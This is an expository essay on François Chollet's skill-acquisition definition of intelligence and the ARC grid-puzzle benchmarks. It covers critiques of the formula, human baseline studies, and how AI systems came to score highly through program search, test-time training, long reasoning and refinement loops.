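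This objection is stronger against Chollet's use of the word "general" than against his formula, which works for any scope of tasks. An evaluator who cared about echolocation or four-dimensional packing could include such tasks and give them high values. Like Chollet, Goldfeder and colleagues want to judge AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. They argue that definitions based on performance leave evaluators with an ever-growing list of skills to test.

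Bennett also objects that Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, treats intelligence as a property of software. Whether a program succeeds depends partly on the hardware that runs it and the environment that determines success. Changing either can change the result while the program stays the same, so Bennett wants to measure the system as a whole. Bennett's survey is less fair when it says that both definitions equate simplicity with generality. Chollet uses the shortest successful program as a reference, but GD is high only if the simplest rule for the training situations fails in evaluation.

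### Computing cost

The formula counts information but not computation. Two learners with the same priors and the same experience get the same score, even if one finds the right program almost immediately and the other finds it after testing trillions of candidates. Chollet wrote that evaluators could add terms for computing, time, energy or risk. He left them out because he considered efficiency with information the most useful focus for AI research at the time.

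Legg and Hutter also deliberately leave resources out of their definition. They argue that if every possible machine has limited resources, the definition need not mention the limit. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent for using so much computation. We would not call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But they also write that trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually succeed without much intelligence. By that reasoning, a measure that ignores the length of the search may give brute force too much credit, which matters more now that models can use a lot of computation on a single problem.

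*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines acquisition efficiency as the gain in a system's useful structure divided by the work the system dissipates while learning. Researchers could report this in bits per joule. A system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but the paper does not conclude that it has no intelligence, and measures the structure it has already acquired separately. *ARC-AGI-3* uses the number of actions taken in its games as a practical proxy for several resources.

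### Is learning efficiency the same as intelligence?

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues against defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so by this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, which would make them far more intelligent than humans. And if one student learns faster at first while another is faster over the last tenth of the material, we cannot use the definition to decide which is more intelligent.

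The memorisation example treats speed as efficiency, but the formula measures how much information a system receives, not how quickly it receives it. The formula also counts all the relevant information against the system, although Chen says the definition assumes unlimited data. Chen's point about children is more serious, though Chollet could accept part of it, since he wants to measure fluid intelligence and not accumulated knowledge. The formula can compare the two students only after somebody has chosen the threshold θ, and a different threshold may reverse the result.

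Choi departs from Chollet more fundamentally, by locating intelligence in finished programs. In John Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and Choi argues that the intelligence is in the rulebook. Choi measures a system's "intelligence density" as log N / C, where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length of its description. A lookup table for multiplication has to grow with every new pair of numbers, so its density falls towards zero. An algorithm handles numbers of any length with a fixed description, so its density grows without limit. The measure clearly distinguishes memorising from generalising, but, as Choi acknowledges, it attributes the author's understanding to the rulebook. Chollet would attribute it to the author.

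Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition. Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but wondered what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to, since the everyday concept of intelligence is too broad for any model to match. The safest answer to this fair question is that the formula describes how well a system learns, which matters for Chollet's purposes whether or not we call it intelligence.

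The name does have consequences outside research. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several kinds of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on performance, and not under one based on acquiring skills. Scores on Chollet's tests have risen greatly since then, so the result for acquiring skills may be out of date, but the two definitions still measure different quantities.

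### Measures that researchers can use

Several groups have replaced parts of the formula with quantities they can calculate. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021) estimates GD from how much a system's model of the world has to change when something new happens, and measures that change by compression. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) calculates how much information it would take to narrow all the hypotheses that fit the training data down to those that generalise well. If one in 1,024 did, for example, it would take 10 bits. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024), which cites Chollet's definition of difficulty, extends this approach to more general sets of hypotheses.

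Researchers can also build tasks whose difficulty they control. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) builds small artificial worlds from combinations of rules and withholds some rules from training. The number and choice of missing rules set the difficulty, and no human frame of reference is needed. By its own account, most of its levels test only local generalisation, and the hardest is a small step towards broad generalisation. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) returns to description length and measures how well a whole agent, not just the model inside it, compresses data.

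A more direct test of learning comes from Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*. They had AI agents play chess, small-board Go, Hex and the dungeon game NetHack. The models' weights stayed fixed, but between rounds each agent could study its games and write tools, strategies and notes for fresh copies of itself. The researchers then tested those copies on games that the agent had not studied. They define plasticity as

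(score after learning − score before learning) / cost of learning,

and usually calculate it up to the point where the agent has made about 90% of its estimated improvement. The cost includes playing the training games and revising the notes, at the model provider's prices. For chess, Go and Hex combined, the results were as follows.

| Model | Gain per $1,000 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 298 |
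| Claude Opus 5 | 233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 (no reliable improvement) |

Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level of play but improved much less per dollar than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the harder chess condition, Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% in the last five rounds, while Sol rose from almost nothing to 36.9%. Chollet wanted tests to distinguish skill, where Fable 5 leads, from efficiency in acquiring it, where Sol leads.

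Plasticity is still quite different from Chollet's measure. It leaves out priors, and these models had surely been trained on a great deal of text about chess and Go before the experiment began. An agent that writes itself a useful chess tool may be drawing on that text rather than learning from its games. The figures also depend on what each company charges, so a price cut would make a model look like a better learner.

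The ranking also changed with the task. In NetHack, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420, while that of Claude Opus 5.5, which was not in the board-game comparison, rose from about 2,000 to 6,000. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend measuring plasticity over a range of tasks, much as Chollet's formula averages over a scope.

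## How the ARC grid puzzles try to test for novelty

In 2019 Chollet used his formula to derive practical requirements for a test, then built ARC to meet as many of them as he could. The table summarises these requirements and how he handled them in ARC.

| Requirement | What Chollet did in ARC |
|---|---|
| State the test's scope, and show that scores predict success at real tasks | Named human-like fluid intelligence as the scope, but had no data on prediction |
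| Make results reproducible | Gave everyone the same puzzles, with answers that a program can check |
| Use tasks unknown to the system and its developers, and say how far they require it to generalise | Gave every puzzle its own rule and kept some puzzles secret. He aimed at broad generalisation but did not measure it |
| Limit experience, so that nobody can buy a score with training data | Supplied only a few worked examples per puzzle, and avoided puzzles for which more data would be easy to generate |
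| List all the priors that the test assumes | Listed four kinds of basic knowledge |
| Treat people and machines fairly | Used no language or real-world facts, and nothing that people would have to practise |

The limit on experience has held up worst. Researchers later wrote programs that generate new examples of the published puzzles, and the networks that Ingram and Merritt reanalysed had trained on up to a million examples of a single puzzle.

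### Solving a small puzzle

Each ARC puzzle starts with a few demonstrations, which are pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The original puzzles have 3.3 demonstrations on average and usually one test input. Grids range from 1 × 1 to 30 × 30, typically about 9 × 10, and use up to ten colours. Chollet published 400 training puzzles and 400 evaluation puzzles, and kept another 200 evaluation puzzles private.

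ARC Prize's *Official Guide* contains a very simple puzzle on 2 × 2 grids. In the first demonstration, the input has a blue square at the top left and three black squares, and the output is all blue. The second input has a yellow square at the bottom left, and its output is all yellow. The third has a pink square at the bottom left, and its output is all pink. The test input has a green square at the bottom right. The rule that fits the demonstrations is to fill the grid with the colour of its one coloured square, so the answer is all green.

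Even here, the test input differs from the demonstrations, none of which contains green or has a coloured square on the right. A solver who followed the rule "use whatever colour is in the left-hand column" would match all three demonstrations but fill the test answer with black.

The test-taker chooses the answer's height and width and draws it from scratch. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s, people instead choose the missing panel of a pattern from several options. An ARC answer counts only if every square is right. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, because a puzzle might be slightly ambiguous or a person might click on the wrong square. After each attempt, the test-taker learnt only whether the answer was right. A puzzle with two test grids scored zero unless both answers were correct. ARC Prize now allows two attempts and scores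 each test grid separately, so one correct answer out of two scores half a point.

### Core Knowledge

Most of the puzzles require more than recognising colours. In one that Ahn, Do and colleagues gave to volunteers, the solver has to find every connected group of fewer than three squares of the same colour and turn it green. The solver must therefore see touching squares as a single object and count the squares in it.

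Chollet took such notions from the theory of Core Knowledge, which the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others have investigated. Chollet listed four kinds:

- **Objects.** Squares that touch or share a colour can form an object. It still exists when something covers part of it, and it can affect another object by touching it. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it meets a blue one.
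- **Goals.** A pair of grids may look like the start and end of a deliberate action, such as a line finding its way round obstacles to a target.
- **Numbers.** The solver may have to count, compare or sort things, or do simple addition and subtraction, with quantities below about ten.
- **Geometry and topology.** This includes straight lines, symmetry, rotation, changes of size, and the difference between inside and outside.

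Chollet admitted that nobody knew exactly what knowledge is innate in humans, and that ARC might not capture it correctly. His later work has not settled the question. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) call the required knowledge innate in *ARC-AGI-2*, but Chollet and colleagues write in their report on the 2025 competition that children acquire it, typically before the age of four. The current versions of both documents have the same date in January 2026.

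If we only want to compare adults with machines, it hardly matters which view is right, because every adult has the knowledge by the time of the test. It matters more if we want to compare how efficiently people and machines learn. A child who learns these notions from four years of looking at things and handling them has had a lot of experience that the test doesn't count, which makes it harder to object to a machine that learned the same notions from its training data.

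The list may also be incomplete. Chollet and colleagues give "objects fall down" as an example of a rule from the first version, but gravity is not among the four kinds of knowledge listed. A solver could work out the direction of movement from the demonstrations, though someone who has seen things fall will probably think of it sooner. Chollet suspected, though, that solvers could manage without the notion of goals, which is on the list.

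Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, had three raters sort 75 puzzles by which of the four kinds of knowledge each mainly required. In a supervised experiment with 40 people, no group of puzzles was significantly harder than the others, though puzzles with more complex rules were harder. This suggests that adults have all four kinds of knowledge. It doesn't show whether the list leaves out a fifth kind, because the raters had only four to choose from.

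### Weaknesses of the first version

Besides the doubts about prediction and priors, Chollet named three weaknesses in 2019. He had no measure of how hard it was to generalise to each puzzle, and hoped to estimate this from how well people did. With only 1,000 puzzles, some of them probably overlapping, there might be a shortcut he had missed. Marking each answer only right or wrong also gave very little information. He would have preferred a program that kept supplying new inputs for the same puzzle, so that a solver's score could depend on how much feedback it needed to get them reliably right. Scoring solvers this way would have been closer to his definition of intelligence.

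Recent results support his concern about marking. *PotARCin* (2026) gave models five further exercises on each puzzle: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. On training puzzles from the first version, with models set to reason only briefly, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew 89.1% of the output grids correctly and Claude 4.6 Opus drew 87.6%. But Gemini passed all five exercises on 58.2% of the puzzles, and Claude on only 37.6%. Scores should fall when a model has five chances to fail, so the useful finding is that two models with nearly the same score on the grids differed by about 20 points on the exercises.

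Chollet planned to find any shortcuts by running public competitions, and the first soon revealed a large one, brute-force program search. The winner in 2020 solved 20% of the private puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues pooled the entries, they found that 49% of the puzzles had been solved by at least one team, mostly by this method.

This worked because many of the rules were short. According to Vahdati and colleagues, most puzzles in the first version take only one or two steps of reasoning. With 100 basic operations, there are 100² = 10,000 two-step programs, which a computer can try quickly, but 100⁵, or ten billion, five-step programs.

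The sets of puzzles also differed in difficulty. In ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the program that won in 2020 scores 39% on the public evaluation puzzles but 17% on a newer hidden set. Its developer could study the public puzzles, which may explain some of the gap, but Chollet and colleagues agree that the public puzzles were generally easier.

### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

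Chollet and his colleagues began work on a second version of ARC in late 2021 and released it in March 2025. They kept the format but removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that a program had solved in 2020. They also compared the remaining puzzles by eye and treated two as redundant if one program could probably solve both.

The new puzzles have larger grids, more objects and more rules that depend on each other. Chollet and colleagues describe one in which the solver has to stack shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of an outline determines which side. In another, the solver has to colour each shape to match the rectangle with the same number of holes. In some puzzles, the solver has to place objects one after another, and each object's position depends on the one before. A search program has to carry out every earlier step in such a puzzle to find the next.

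The change made brute force less effective, as intended. The 2020 winner's program scored 17% on the first version's semi-private puzzles and 1.6% on the second's. Removing puzzles that such programs had already solved made a drop likely, but the new puzzles evidently included few that the program could solve.

The second version has 1,000 public training puzzles, some of them from the first version, and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. Chollet and his colleagues used results from human testers to balance the evaluation sets, so that people's average accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between sets. They call these sets "calibrated". The training set is not calibrated, and its puzzles range from very easy to very difficult.

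ARC Prize also began to publish costs alongside scores. ARC Prize (2025) reasoned that brute-force search could solve any ARC puzzle with unlimited time and resources, so a score without a cost is little evidence of intelligence. It put the human cost at $17 per puzzle, based on what it had paid its testers, but thought people could probably do the work for $2–5. For AI systems, it uses the retail price of running the model. Cost is only a rough substitute for the efficiency in Chollet's formula, because the human figure includes a fee for turning up and the AI figure excludes the company's spending on training.

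### Three degrees of secrecy

ARC's evaluation puzzles are divided into three sets by who can see them. Anyone can download the public set. Only a few trusted people have access to the private set, which ARC Prize uses to pick the winners of its competition. Competition entries run without internet access.

That arrangement excludes most leading commercial models, because they run on their owners' computers. ARC Prize therefore added a semi-private set of puzzles in mid-2024, which it sends to the company whose model it is testing. Companies must agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some of it may leak over time. It hopes to stay ahead of leaks by releasing a new version of the test roughly every year.

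Information about a private test set can leak even if nobody outside ever sees a puzzle. All four contests from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles to score programs, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that competitors received about 10,000 scores in total. A competitor who changes one part of a program and sees the score rise has learnt a little about the hidden puzzles. In 2025, ARC Prize used the semi-private set for the rankings during the contest and saved the private set for the final result.

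ARC Prize also checks for overfitting by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. It accepts an outside team's result on the second version only if the two scores are within three percentage points of each other. The limit for the first version is ten points, because its public puzzles are easier.

This comparison can expose a system that has memorised the public puzzles. It is much less likely to expose domain-specific overfitting, since training on artificial lookalikes should help about equally with both sets. Calibrating the sets to be statistically alike, which ARC Prize wants so that it can compare scores, makes the problem worse because the more alike they are, the better the public puzzles prepare a system for the hidden ones. Chollet and colleagues now accept that developers can overfit even a well-designed test in this way.

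### How well people do

In 2019, Chollet had little evidence that people could solve ARC. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. Two people later took the first version's private set, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. Psychologists have since tested far more people, and ARC Prize ran its own study for the second version.

| Study | People | Puzzles | Average success |
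|---|---|---|---|
| LeGris and colleagues | 783 | First version, training | 76.2% |
| LeGris and colleagues | 946 | First version, public evaluation | 64.2% |
| Ahn and colleagues, supervised | 40 | 75 training puzzles, first version | 89.5% |
| Ahn and colleagues, online | 220 | The same 75 | 80.1% |
| Chollet and colleagues | 407 | Candidates for the second version | 62% |

For *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Most got five random puzzles, with three attempts at each, and about ten people tried each puzzle. On the public evaluation set, people got 47.8% right at the first attempt and 60.2% within two. A third of them solved every puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. About a quarter dropped out early, so the researchers estimate that the true average for three attempts is between 55.9% and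 68.9%.

Ahn and colleagues gave each person up to 75 puzzles in two hours, which let them test Chollet's guess that practice would not help people. In the online experiment, people started drawing sooner as they went on but became slightly less accurate. The researchers found no evidence that earlier puzzles helped with later ones, although tiredness could have hidden a small benefit. Even among people who solved more than ten puzzles, the share of attempted puzzles they solved ranged from 13.7% to 100%.

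ARC Prize tested the second version of the puzzles on people in 90-minute sessions in a conference room, paying them $115–150 plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. How well they did was not clearly related to their occupation or their self-reported experience of programming, mathematics or puzzles. This supports the claim that solving the puzzles takes no specialised knowledge.

It is less clear how much harder the second version is for people. ARC Prize announced that it kept "the same relative ease for humans", but *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and five minutes on one from the second. Other studies report quite different times. Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes for the second version, and the workers in LeGris and colleagues' study spent more than four minutes per attempt even on the first version's training puzzles,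 including the time to draw the answer.

### What "humans can solve every task" means

ARC Prize lists a human score of 100% for the second version because at least two people solved each puzzle. The selection process guaranteed this score, since ARC Prize discarded every candidate puzzle with fewer than two solvers. If a puzzle had several test grids, Chollet and colleagues kept it as long as two people had each solved at least one of them. Nobody is known to have solved all the puzzles in one of the evaluation sets.

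Some very hard puzzles could pass this filter by luck. Suppose only one person in nine is able to solve a certain puzzle, and nine people try it. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ ≈ 0.26,

so about a quarter of such puzzles would get through. *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises this possibility and notes that more than 300 candidates had failed the test, which suggests that the authors wrote a good many puzzles of this kind.

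A group can solve far more puzzles than its average member if the members fail on different ones. In a study for *ARCANA* (2026), a separate test of analogies, people got an average of 69% of the answers right, but in the same set of answers, 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people.

The average score for individuals on the second version depends on which puzzles we count. ARC Prize gave it as 60% at the launch. Chollet and colleagues later reported 66% of test grids, or 75% when they averaged by puzzle. The LessWrong essay argues that the easier training puzzles raise the 75% figure. It calculates that an average of 4.8 people solved each semi-private puzzle, out of nine or ten who tried, so the average for that set is at most 53%. But Chollet and colleagues say that between two and ten people tried each puzzle. If many puzzles had fewer than nine testers, the true figure would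 be higher.

These averages probably understate what people can do. ARC Prize counted a puzzle as attempted if a tester had looked at it for more than five seconds. Testers had a fixed time and earned $5 per solution, so they could make more money by skipping the hard puzzles. LeGris and colleagues distinguish performance, which depends on pay and motivation, from competence, which is whether a person could solve the puzzle at all. In their study, only about ten ordinary internet workers tried each puzzle, but 790 of the 800 public puzzles were solved by at least one of them.

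Some failures may be due to ambiguous puzzles. On one pattern that people had to complete, Ahn and colleagues found that 54 people gave the correct answer at the first attempt, but more gave one of three particular wrong answers. Many had apparently found a different rule that seemed to fit. ARC Prize says that some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous, which is one reason it allows two attempts. According to the LessWrong essay, there were probably enough ambiguous puzzles to keep any system from scoring above 95%. Scores in late 2026 are above that mark, so solvers must be able to find the intended answer to most puzzles in two attempts, unless the models have learnt the puzzle writers' habits.

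The average and the 100% are useful for different comparisons. A machine that scored 70% on the second version would have beaten a typical paid volunteer on most of these estimates. It would still have failed three in ten of the puzzles, all of which at least two volunteers had solved, at least in part, within a few minutes and without training.

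## How AI systems came to solve the grid puzzles, and what that shows

For five years after Chollet released ARC, no machine matched the average person on it. The best competition entry of 2020 solved 20% of the private puzzles, and GPT-4o, a leading language model of 2024, solved about 5% of a similar hidden set. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed ten models at 98.5% on the first version, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had also reached 95.8% on the second. It is unlikely that ten models from three companies got the same score by chance, so the missing 1.5% probably comes from one or two puzzles that are faulty, ambiguous or unusually hard.

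Four methods produced most of the early progress. The table gives a well-known example of each. The scores come from different hidden sets, so small differences between rows mean little.

| System | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 contest | Program search | 20% | 1.6% | — |
| The ARChitects, 2024 | Test-time training | 53.5% | — | — |
| OpenAI's o3, December 2024 (cheaper setting) | Long reasoning | 75.7% | 4% | $20–200 |
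| NVARC, 2025 | Test-time training | — | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software, 2025 | Refinement loop | — | 54% | $31 |

### Program search

The brute-force search that dominated the 2020 contest could find rules that its developer had not written into it, but only by combining grid operations that the developer had included, such as rotating a shape or filling an area with colour. This is close to Chollet's example of the engineer who writes a solution into a program. The 2020 winner's performance dropped sharply on puzzles with longer rules, which fits his critique.

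Language models helped guide the search. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt sampled many Python programs per puzzle from GPT-4o and kept those that reproduced the demonstrations, as Nguyen and Trinh (2026) mention in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. This is roughly the combination of language models and program search that Chollet had recommended to Patel.

A program can reproduce all the demonstrations and still be wrong. One example is the left-hand-column rule for the 2 × 2 puzzle in ARC Prize's guide.

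### Test-time training

A neural network normally uses the same weights for every question, but in test-time training the solver adjusts them for each puzzle. Given three demonstrations, it hides the output of one, trains the network to produce that output from the other two, and then does the same with each of the others. Three exercises are far too few, so the solver makes more by rotating, reflecting or recolouring every grid in the puzzle in the same way. The eight ways to rotate or reflect a grid alone turn three exercises into 24. The network then attempts the real test input. Nguyen and Trinh cite an experiment by Akyürek and colleagues in which this kind of training improved accuracy on ARC.

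The ARChitects, the team that reached 53.5% in 2024, also used these variants to choose between answers. Their network assigned each candidate grid a probability, and the solver recalculated it after turning or recolouring the whole puzzle, because a correct answer should remain probable in every version. In 2025, the team increased the number of versions from 8 to 32, which made the choice more stable. They then replaced the network with one that repeatedly revises a whole grid, and came second with 16.53% on ARC-AGI-2.

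The 2025 winner, NVARC, came from two employees of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget. They built on the ARChitects' earlier design, using a network of about four billion parameters and many artificial puzzles. They scored 24.03% on the private set at a cost of only $0.20 a puzzle.

Test-time training supports Chollet's view that a solver has to adapt to each new task. It also weakens his comparison of deep networks with lookup tables, because the network learns something about a particular rule from a handful of examples. But some of the system's priors come from its developers, who chose the rotations and recolourings because they knew ARC's rules usually still hold after such changes.

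### Long reasoning

OpenAI's o3 adapted to each puzzle through its chain of thought, without changing its weights. ARC Prize tested it at two settings in December 2024. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5%, using about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize first estimated the cost of the six-sample setting at $20 a puzzle and later at $200, so the 1,024-sample setting would have cost between about $3,400 and $34,000 a puzzle. ARC Prize's figure for a human tester was $17.

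The price of such results fell quickly. In August 2026 Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, matched o3's 87.5%. It also solved 42.4% of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.45 a puzzle, whereas o3 at its cheaper setting had solved 4%.

The comparison between base models and reasoning models left open whether the improvement came from thinking at test time or from the extra training that reasoning models receive. Results for Qwen3.8-27B also help answer this question. According to Nguyen and Trinh, ARC Prize measured the model at 22.8% on ARC-AGI-2 when it was set to reason briefly and 42.4% when it was set to reason at length. Because the model had the same weights, and therefore the same training, in both runs, the near-doubling of its score is good evidence for Chollet's claim that what a system does during the test matters. The comparison doesn't show how much such reasoning would help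 on tasks unlike any in the model's training.

Chollet and colleagues interpret a chain of thought as a program written in ordinary language, which the model extends as it explores and checks ideas. They quote examples of models rejecting a proposed rule because it breaks one of the puzzle's constraints, then searching for another. The amount of reasoning does not reliably show how hard a puzzle is, because a model may produce far more than it needs. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which Google set up to reason for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

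### Refinement loops

A refinement loop runs a similar cycle of proposing and checking in software around the model. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes the version built by the company Poetiq. The software prompts a model to write code to solve the puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. It then combines several independent runs to make the final answer more reliable.

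ARC Prize tested Poetiq's software loop with Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. The loop raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31, about 38 times as much.

Jeremy Berman's loop writes candidate programs in plain English and improves them by a process modelled on evolution. Pang's writes Python and builds up a library of reusable code. The solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) produces many candidate solutions and then judges the reasoning behind them. In February 2026 it reached 72.9% at $38.99 a puzzle, the highest verified score at the time.

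ARC Prize (2025) wrote that from the standpoint of information theory "refinement is intelligence". This seems too strong, at least for loops like Poetiq's. A puzzle's demonstrations give the software a ready-made, exact way to check a program, and most tasks outside mathematics and programming have no comparable check. People also designed the loop. When an observer objected that Poetiq's method was specific to ARC, the company agreed that the solver was specialised but said the larger system behind it was meant for general use. By Chollet's reasoning, we should credit the designers with a specialised loop and credit the model only with the proposals it makes inside that loop.

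Dividing the credit this way became harder in 2026. Chollet and colleagues had expected AI companies to move general refinement methods into their own services, where customers couldn't see them. By June, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the best result from an outside refinement loop four months earlier. If the model now controls when an idea is tested and revised, it is doing the work that Poetiq's engineers did, and by Chollet's argument it deserves the credit.

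### The 2026 competition

Companies reveal little about how they train their leading models, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* requires prizewinners to publish their code. Each entry runs offline on four modest Nvidia chips and has at most 12 hours to attempt 240 puzzles, an average of three minutes each.

The ARC Prize target was 85% from the first contest in 2024, and nobody reached it that year or the next. According to Faisal, ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026 that four teams had reached it on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

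Neither account explains how Chen's system works. Its score shows that solving these puzzles no longer requires a giant commercial model or a large budget at test time. The score does not show how much the system was trained beforehand, because the rules limit computing only during the test. Other researchers can investigate that after studying the published code.

Nguyen and Trinh, who worked under the same limits, published a detailed breakdown of what helped. Their version of Qwen3.8-27B began at 26.81% on the semi-private set and ended at 44.03%, slightly above what ARC Prize had measured for the original model without a time limit. They had trained it on 1,036 of its own solutions whose final answers were correct, but most of the improvement came from how they ran it. The model had time to write about 62,000 tokens per test grid, enough for one long attempt but not two, so they gave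 every grid a long first attempt before starting any second one. After each answer, the model also wrote a program and checked it on the demonstrations. A second model, which has 125 billion parameters but uses only six billion at a time, reached 56.67% with a tool for checking programs.

These gains came mainly from better use of the test period rather than more knowledge of ARC, which again supports Chollet's emphasis on adaptation. But Nguyen and Trinh made 189 scored runs on the same 120 hidden puzzles, so their best results may be partly due to luck and tuning.

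### Practice puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training puzzles, but developers got round Chollet's limit on training data by making their own. NVARC's network trained on 3.26 million samples, including altered copies. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating more than 2.3 million puzzles for a model of about 200 million parameters, using symmetry, paths across the grid and cellular automata, in which each square changes according to its neighbours.

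Adding synthetic puzzles to the training data doesn't always help. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, rejecting any rule that behaved too much like an earlier one and any puzzle that a simple shortcut could solve. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles raised the average score of NVARC's network from 28.96% to 31.72%. Versions trained on the synthetic puzzles, alone or with the real ones, did no better.

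One possible reason is that the synthetic puzzles did not look enough like ARC's. The output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10.2% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 69.8% in the public evaluation set. If that explains the result, it supports Chollet's view that training data mostly improves skill on tasks similar to that data. But the network had already trained on millions of synthetic samples, so it may have had little left to learn from more of them.

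### Did the models already know ARC?

The clearest sign that commercial models had been trained on ARC data is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being given it. ARC Prize's files store each colour as a number, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The prompts it sends to models contain the numbers but mention neither ARC nor colours. Yet in ARC Prize's test, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and correctly called 6 magenta. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC must be well represented in the model's training data.

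This is convincing evidence of exposure to ARC, but not of exposure to the hidden puzzles. ARC's colour scheme appears in public code and discussions across the web, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how much any overfitting raised scores.

Some models had practised on real puzzles. Besides o3, *PotARCin* names Claude Opus 4.6 as a model reported to have trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training set. ARC Prize allows this, and intends those puzzles to teach test-takers the Core Knowledge the test assumes. But the score then measures both learning from a few demonstrations and whatever the model gained from practice, in unknown proportions.

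Recall alone can't explain a score of 95.8% on hidden puzzles that each have their own rule. A model that does this well must be able to work out rules it hasn't met in exactly that form, which Chollet didn't think deep networks could do when he wrote in 2019. But developers now know the format, the usual kinds of objects and operations, and much about the puzzle writers' habits, so a new grid puzzle is a known unknown even if its rule is new. The scores therefore show that models can generalise across rules within a familiar type of task, but not whether they could cope with an unfamiliar type. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored only 7.78% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, though the games also make other demands.

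### Can a model reuse the rule it found?

Someone who has understood a puzzle can usually do more than complete one grid. The five exercises in *PotARCin* test this on the 400 training puzzles from the first version. For each puzzle, Beger, Yi and Mitchell, who designed the exercises, use one program that produces new examples of the rule and another that applies it, so that a computer can mark any answer. The model sees the usual demonstrations and does each exercise in a fresh session:

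- **Definition:** write a Python program for the rule, which has to work on hundreds of further examples.
- **Classification:** decide which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule, and get all five right.
- **Generation:** invent a new pair that follows it.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks it, without changing too much.
- **Inversion:** look at an output grid and supply an input that would lead to it.

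The five models tested drew 63–89% of the ordinary output grids correctly, but passed all five exercises on only 21–58% of the puzzles. The models ranked differently on the two measures. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on ordinary grids, at 63.4%, but passed all five exercises on 38.6% of puzzles, compared with 72.9% and 20.6% for MiniMax M2.5. On one puzzle, GPT-5.4 produced the right grid but failed every exercise.

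The team also wrote 50 new puzzles by hand, which they judged to be between the two ARC versions in difficulty. No model passed all five exercises on more than 8% of these. Models were especially bad at spotting mistakes made by people. They accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong grids people had produced for the new puzzles, probably because human mistakes often follow a rule that is nearly right.

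These figures look worse than they are. A model with an 80% chance of passing each exercise independently would pass all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). *PotARCin* compares the results with what independent exercises would give, and every model did better than that. The study also had no proper human comparison group. Two or three colleagues tried each new puzzle but only had to draw the ordinary output grid, so nobody knows how many people would pass all five exercises. Most of the models ran at a low reasoning setting, and all are older than those that nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2.

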